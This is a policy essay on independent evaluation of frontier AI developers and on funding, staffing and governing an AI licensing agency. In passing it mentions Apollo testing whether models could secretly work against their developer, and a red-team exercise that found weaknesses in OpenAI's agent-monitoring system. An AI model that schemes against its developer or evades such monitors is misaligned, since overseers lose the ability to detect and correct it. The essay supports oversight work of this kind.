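According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers provide access and tokens. In August METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Anthropic could not cut off that money, but it could end the access METR needs for its work.

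Anthropic will pay its other main evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's annual funding. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

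OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring | METR sets priorities within agreed access |
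| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site; approved staff and documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a developer can control information without vetoing a report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

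Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

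The restrictions on conversations matter most. A bank supervisor can ask a junior employee about something that looks odd, but an OpenAI employee worried about a model would have to tell the company he was talking to Apollo, and might stay silent. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the investigations and considers all four organisations good choices, but concludes that the access does not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right. Even brief inside access has produced results. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent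 three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

But neither programme has yet shown whether embedded evaluators will report something that seriously embarrasses their host. METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since receiving its new access, but it presents both as external reviews. Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027 if it began work on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

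### Stricter rules leave fewer candidates

Independent evaluators come from the same small group of people as the developers' safety researchers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI. METR is now examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them but depends on both for access. An evaluator's success can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator more open to such an offer might avoid offending a possible buyer.

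Suppose that 100 people could do a regulator's most difficult tests, and that 70 of them have worked for a developer in the past two years. If the regulator refused to hire anyone who had worked for a developer in that time, it would have 30 candidates. If it instead kept each recruit away from cases involving her former employer, all 100 could apply. If there were four developers, a recruit barred from examining one could still examine the other three. She would have to sell any shares in her former employer before starting, because a decision about a rival could change their value.

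Restrictions on later jobs can discourage people too. *Closing the Revolving Door* (2022), by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, studied a rule that stops federal employees above a certain salary from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. An unusually large number of employees earned just under that salary. The paper estimated that, in agencies with broad powers and frequent dealings with well-paid industries, about a third of affected regulators gave up around 5 percent of their potential pay to avoid the restriction. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. The results suggest that some officials value an industry career enough to let it affect their work, but also that even a mild restriction can make a senior post less attractive.

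For AI researchers the cost could be much higher. At the hypothetical developer's salary of £435,000, a researcher barred from the whole industry for two years would give up £870,000, minus whatever she earned elsewhere. Her knowledge would also go out of date. A one-year ban limited to developers she had recently examined would cost her far less, but she could join a competitor immediately. A regulator could then have trouble telling whether she had been strict with one developer because its model was dangerous or because she hoped to work for its rival.

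## Paying for and staffing an AI licensing agency

Rules on employees' shareholdings and later jobs can protect an AI licensing agency only if it has posts to fill and money to pay for them. Nobody in Washington has settled where the posts or the money would come from. By the end of November 2026, the proposals included a government agency funded by fees, a private regulator funded by developers, and auditors hired by each developer.

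### The proposals compared

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes a government agency that would license AI developers and charge them fees. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Both plans are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms at their expense and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

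In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to use outside auditors. California and Illinois have passed audit laws. Some critics of the Hassabis plan would rather have taxpayers pay for the regulator.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who sets the total | Who chooses and directs the examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licensing agency | Regulated firms | Not stated; Congress, if it copied the FDA | The agency |
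| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Not stated | The body, under a partly independent board |
| FINRA-like body in the Bloomberg report | Undecided | Undecided | The body, reporting to the SEC |
| Auditors under the accord | Not stated; probably each developer | Probably each developer and its auditor, by contract | The developer chooses; the auditor directs its own staff |
| State audit laws | Normally each developer | Normally the same kind of contract | Normally the same, though California will validate auditors |
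| Tax-funded agency | Taxpayers | Congress | The agency |

### A government agency living on fees or taxes

ControlAI argues that fees would align the agency's incentives and make it act promptly. The agency would issue separate licences for training a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and for applications built on a licensed model. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach the data-centre threshold, so the agency could collect fees from far more companies than the few that train frontier models.

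ControlAI also wants the agency to prohibit superintelligence and AI systems that improve other AI systems, which some of the largest developers are trying to build. The agency would have to stop the main projects of companies that paid much of its budget, and might then lose fee income and have to dismiss some of its staff. Fees from data centres would replace some of that income. ControlAI calls the FDA's fee system proven, but an agency that copied all of it would also have to negotiate with the industry every five years.

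Commissioners from both parties, serving staggered terms, would lead the agency. This structure offers less protection from political pressure than it used to, because the President can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will following the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The President could therefore dismiss a commissioner for refusing a licence to a favoured company, although the Senate would have to confirm her successor.

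Congress has not adopted ControlAI's plan, which is older than the others and still refers to the US AI Safety Institute, a name the government dropped in June 2025. A similar, more recent proposal, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, was still a framework and not an introduced bill on 28 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. If they paid only on approval and renewal, the authority's income would vary widely from year to year.

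A tax-funded agency would avoid these problems. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a blog post attacking the Hassabis plan, argues that an examiner should not draw a salary from the companies she examines. It proposes that the regulator employ its own engineers and pay them with public money.

Thomas objects that appropriations are unstable and that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, roughly what a good AI engineer costs. The US evaluation centre's $10 million appropriation is evidence for his first point. Funding the agency through taxes also leaves it exposed to the President, who has already stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

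No bill to create a tax-funded AI licensing agency is close to passing Congress. Lawmakers have proposed a cabinet-level department to oversee AI, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in July Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day. Anthropic later circulated a narrower bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

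### A private regulator on the FINRA model

Hassabis argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the body should take industry money because it would need a lot of funding to attract excellent researchers and run large tests. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, which would effectively make the body a licensing agency.

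The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, according to the Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Senator Dave McCormick as another supporter of the idea. Part of the organisation already exists in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk. Lawfare noted in April that every major developer except xAI belongs to it. However, the forum cannot make a developer join or obey it.

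Tech Trenches objects that developers would pay the examiners and also help design the first tests. Because those tests would decide which models counted as frontier models, developers would have some influence over who needed a review. Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests, but only "eventually". In his defence, the people who know how to test these models mostly work for developers, and a body that waited until it could test without their help might not start for years.

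FINRA's record gives some reason for worry. Tech Trenches cites the legal scholar Andrew Tuch, who read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers. None of those cases concerned advice on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. The low count could also mean that few bankers broke the rules or that the SEC handled the serious cases, so it does not show that fees made FINRA lenient.

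FINRA is also under much less financial pressure from any one firm than an AI body would be. In 2024 it collected $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from more than 3,000 member firms, an average of roughly $300,000 each, so losing one firm's payments would barely affect its budget.

Thomas works out the details that Hassabis leaves open. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the private regulator, within upper and lower limits set by Congress. The regulator would propose its own budget, and a government supervisor would approve it. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats; FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. This rule would produce governors whom developers respect, as Thomas intends,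 but it would also let developers veto the people who are supposed to restrain them.

American courts do not allow a private body to make binding rules without government approval. The government supervisor would therefore need enough experts to tell a good safety rule from a bad one. Thomas doubts that the SEC could do this, because it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge cyber or biological tests. He would build the supervisor around the US evaluation centre instead.

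Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. This claim seems too strong, since Thomas cites a similar body for the electricity grid under a different federal agency.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but does not think they can replace public oversight. The government's need for expertise supports that view. A private regulator could pay its staff more and hire them faster, but the government would still need its own specialists to supervise it.

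The White House has not settled on a plan. In July, its chief of staff was reviewing Bessent's proposal, and Bloomberg could not establish who would pay for the new body or what tests it would run. On 4 October, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. Hassabis had wanted the body he proposed to be running before the end of 2026.

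### Auditors whom developers hire

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House AI accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. The accord rests on the belief that each company is responsible for making its own technology safe. Each signatory promises to hire an "independent external auditor or evaluator", set up internal controls and a team to check them, and have a board committee receive the reports. The companies could start immediately, without waiting for Congress.

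Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit a developer or what makes an auditor independent. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its worst risks out of the audit, and still keep its promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and might profit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the accord sets no single testing method.

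The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. That could expose them to antitrust claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California enacted laws around the time of the accord that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Such laws can give a state an outside check on developers without hiring dozens of AI researchers, which few states could afford.

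The strongest objection is that a validated auditor can be competent and still fear losing a client. In the Gujarat experiment, factories' own auditors concealed most breaches of the pollution limit until the rules changed on how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. A state that validates auditors could also assign them to clients.

Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay evaluators, but the pay could not depend on the result, according to a Reuters report carried by Iran's Mehr News Agency. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator who reported a danger could still lose next year's contract.

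### Six companies to share the bill

All these arrangements would collect fees from very few developers. When one of 95 reactors closes, the others' annual fees rise by about 1 percent. If six developers funded an AI agency equally and one left, the other five would each pay 20 percent more. If two left, the remaining four would each pay 50 percent more. A developer could leave by failing, merging with another or deciding to build smaller models.

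Each of the six developers would supply about 17 percent of the agency's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Unlike that bank, a developer could not switch to a more lenient regulator and keep selling the same models in the United States.

The number of licensees depends on the threshold set by law. Thomas would start licensing at 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of models now exceed. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework covers companies that train very large models and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A lower threshold would bring in more fee-paying companies, but some of them would have little money.

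If the licensing threshold were based on what a model can do, the cost of training a model that meets it would fall over time. Tech Trenches cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training roughly triples each year. At that pace, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years. If the regulator did not raise the threshold, many small companies would cross it, and charging them an equal share of the agency's costs could ruin them.

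### How the EU charges large platforms

The European Commission already charges a small group of technology companies for supervising them. Under the Digital Services Act, it oversees online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their owners pay a yearly fee, and in the first year the Commission set out to recover about €45 million. Leaving aside adjustments for services that join during the year, the formula is:

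fee for a service = cost of supervision × (its monthly EU users ÷ monthly EU users of all the supervised services)

The act caps each company's fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous year. Suppose supervision costs €50 million and a company has 20 percent of the users. Its share would be €10 million, but if its net income was €4 billion, the cap would limit its fee to €2 million. The Commission would divide the other €8 million among companies that had not reached their caps. A company that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to pay for the rest.

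Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting them. The Commission had adopted its method for counting users in its decisions on individual companies. The court held that such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court did not object to charging platforms. It left the two fees in force while the Commission corrected the mistake, for at most 12 months after the judgments became final, so neither company could demand an immediate refund.

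The EU's formula, which caps fees at 0.05 percent of net income, would be a poor fit for American AI developers. An agency could raise $300 million under that cap only if its licensees together made at least $600 billion in profit. A developer may also take in tens of billions of dollars and still report a loss because it spends even more on chips and electricity. It would then pay no fee, even though it might be training the most dangerous model.

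### Revenue, computing power or review hours

A levy on revenue would raise money even from developers that run at a loss, since they still have sales. Small companies would pay little. But Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and the agency would have to decide how much of that revenue came from AI. The levy would also raise almost nothing from a company that gave its model away.

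Computing power is closer to what makes a model worth reviewing. Thomas would charge the companies that sell it, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would then raise money from foreign and freely downloadable models whenever they ran on American computers, and no single developer could threaten much of the regulator's income. The levy could be tiny. According to Tech Trenches, the four largest cloud companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, and $300 million is about 0.04 percent of that. However, people who use the same computers to forecast the weather or design drugs would also pay, and some of the largest sellers of computing power develop frontier models themselves.

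Charging by review hours makes each company pay for the work it causes and gives it a reason to submit a clear application. It also makes a developer's first model expensive before the model has earned anything. To reduce its fees, a company might avoid asking the agency for early advice or combine several improvements into one large release.

A company's fee can differ greatly depending on whether the agency bases it on revenue, computing power or number of reviews. In an invented example, an agency has to recover $300 million from six companies. The largest has 50 percent of their AI revenue, uses 35 percent of their computing power and accounts for two of the year's 12 equal-sized reviews. A start-up has 1 percent of the revenue, uses 10 percent of the computing power and accounts for one review.

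| Method of dividing $300 million | Largest company pays | Start-up pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $50 million | $50 million |
| Revenue | $150 million | $3 million |
| Computing power | $105 million | $30 million |
| Review hours | $50 million | $25 million |

Fees based on revenue would most fairly reflect what each company can afford, but the agency would depend on the largest company for half its budget. Fees based on computing power would spread the cost a little more evenly. Capping any one company's share would also help, but the others would have to pay more.

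### A $300 million agency

A mixed system, like the NRC's, would charge for review hours first and divide the remaining costs among licensees. This illustration also uses an invented agency, with a budget of $300 million, about 30 times the US evaluation centre's appropriation and a little under a third of the NRC's budget. Its 250 direct reviewers each work 1,481 productive hours a year, the NRC's figure.

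$300 million ÷ (250 × 1,481 hours) = about $810 an hour

The rate is more than double the NRC's because each reviewer's hours have to cover expensive computing and higher salaries as well as managers, lawyers and offices. A review that takes 20,000 hours would cost the applicant $16.2 million. The six licensees would share whatever the reviews did not recover. In millions of dollars:

| | 12 reviews, six companies | 4 reviews, six companies | 4 reviews, four companies |
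|---|---|---|---|
| Income from reviews | 194.5 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Costs left to share | 105.5 | 235.2 | 235.2 |
| Levy per company | 17.6 | 39.2 | 58.8 |
| Average total per company | 50 | 50 | 75 |

When the number of reviews falls from 12 to four, each company's levy more than doubles, even though the agency's costs don't rise. A developer that submits nothing in a year with four reviews would still pay $39.2 million to keep reviewers available for its competitors. If two companies then left, its levy would rise by another 50%.

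The agency could cut its staff in slow years, but it would then have too few reviewers when the next wave of models arrived. AI developers tend to release models soon after their competitors do, so a wave might last only a few weeks. One reviewer works about 123 productive hours a month. The agency would need 162 of its 250 reviewers to finish a 20,000-hour review within the 30 days that Hassabis suggests, so it could not do two such reviews at once.

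To license models faster, the agency would have to start work well before the developer finished the model, or make its final review much smaller. For instance, if reviewers had already approved the developer's tests and security, they might need only 5,000 hours for the final review, and the same staff could handle six models in a month. Early access would therefore speed up licensing more than a modest budget increase.

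### Fees and the cost of delay

Even $50 million a year is a small sum for a large developer. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its run-rate revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion. An equal $50 million share of the agency's budget would be about 0.1 percent of that.

A delay could cost much more than the yearly fee. Anthropic would earn about $129 million a day at that rate, but it would not lose all of that by holding back a new model, because customers would keep paying for the old ones. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, a 30-day delay would cost about $386 million in sales, nearly eight times the fee. The delay would cost the same as the fee if the model raised revenue by only 1.3 percent.

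These are sales, not profits, and some customers would buy a month later, though a rival might win others for good. A large developer would therefore probably press an agency much harder over a delay than over a fee, and would press just as hard over delays if taxpayers funded the agency.

The fee would matter more to a small developer. For a company at the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's framework, an equal share would be 10 percent of annual AI revenue, more than a month's worth. Such a company might well prefer a 30-day delay to paying the fee.

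### Finding the first examiners

Funding alone would not give a new agency 250 good reviewers on its first day. One way to begin is with the model registry Hadfield proposes, which would be staffed so that officials learn from developers' disclosures and could grow into whatever regulator later proves necessary. A few dozen people could run the registry and compare what all the developers reported. They would learn much of what a licensing agency needs to ask before it had to refuse anyone a licence. The drawback is that dangerous models might go on sale while the staff were learning.

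Thomas would turn the US evaluation centre's testing team into the supervisor of the private regulator and leave the centre's work on technical standards at NIST, which does not regulate. The private regulator would have its own full-time staff, and developers would lend it experts to help draft rules. He also suggests licensing the safety officers inside each company. An officer who signed off on a misleading test could lose her licence, which would give her a reason to resist her employer. But her employer would still pay her salary, so the regulator would need to repeat some of her tests.

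Paying all 250 reviewers Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year would cost $250 million, leaving too little for computing and everything else. Most of the work does not require such expensive staff. With 30 researchers at $1 million each and 220 other reviewers at an average cost of $300,000, the agency would spend $96 million on reviewers and have $204 million left.

### What safeguards would fix, and what they would cost

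A statutory formula would fix how the agency divides its costs, so officials could not offer or negotiate a lower bill for any company. If the formula did not expire every five years, developers also could not demand faster reviews in return for supporting its renewal, as drug companies can. But a statutory formula would be hard to change, and Congress might choose a measure of computing power that made sense in 2027 but little sense in 2030. Congress could instead set the principle and the limits in the act and let the agency update the technical details through public rulemaking. The EU's defeat in court shows that the agency would have to follow that procedure exactly.

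The agency should put developers' fees into a single pool and pay all its examiners from it, so that a developer could not cut off the salary of an examiner who had failed its model. The agency would still lose a sixth of its income if a developer closed. Pooling could also make careful companies subsidize careless ones, unless the agency still billed each applicant for its review hours.

A multi-year reserve can cover the lost fees when a payer leaves. In the illustration, when two companies leave, the annual levy on each of the other four rises by $19.6 million, or $78.4 million in all. A reserve of $150 million could cover that increase for nearly two years, long enough to find new licensees or shrink the agency without rushing. The six companies could build the reserve over five years by each paying an extra $5 million a year. Congress would also have to let the agency keep the money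 and spend it without a new appropriation, which the NRC generally cannot do. Legislators would lose some control, and they would be tempted to take back a large unspent balance.

Taxpayers could fund a core of the agency's work, such as research on new dangers and the writing of secret tests, which protects the public and isn't tied to any one application. Thomas would also have taxpayers fund tests of freely downloadable foreign models, whose developers have no reason to pay an American regulator. If taxes covered $90 million of the $300 million budget, each company's levy would fall from $58.8 million to about $41 million, assuming four reviews and four companies. The agency could also keep its best specialists if fees collapsed. But $90 million is nine times the evaluation centre's appropriation, and this funding would be exposed to shutdowns and to political anger over an unpopular refusal.

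Fees should not depend on when the agency decides. The drug fee law put income at risk if the FDA missed too many deadlines, and approvals bunched just before the deadlines. An AI agency could publish its review times and explain long delays without losing money for them. It also should not have to approve a model automatically when a deadline passes. Developers would be less certain when to expect a decision, and given the sums in the Anthropic example, they would object strongly. An agency with no financial penalty for slowness may also become slow. A target date that reviewers can extend by publishing a reason seems a reasonable compromise.

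Special pay authority would help fill the scarcest posts. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000, so the agency would need an exemption even to pay reviewers $300,000. Raising 30 researchers from that level to $1 million would cost $21 million a year, which would add about $57 to the agency's hourly rate. Thomas may be right that Congress would never allow a civil servant to earn so much, but the alternatives include both a self-regulatory body and a private non-profit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect auditors. The SEC appoints the board's members, and its chair earned more than $600,000 in 2024. Higher pay makes it easier to recruit people from developers and to keep them, but it doesn't remove the conflicts of interest that come from owning shares in their former employers or having friends who still work there.

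The agency should also choose the examiners itself, including any outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their embedded evaluators, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the developer. If the agency assigned evaluators, a developer could object only to a declared conflict of interest, such as an evaluator's recent work for a rival. But few evaluators are good enough. If four organisations could do the work and three had to withdraw because of past contracts, the agency would have only one to assign. It would then need its own examiners, and developers would have to accept them even if they disliked them.
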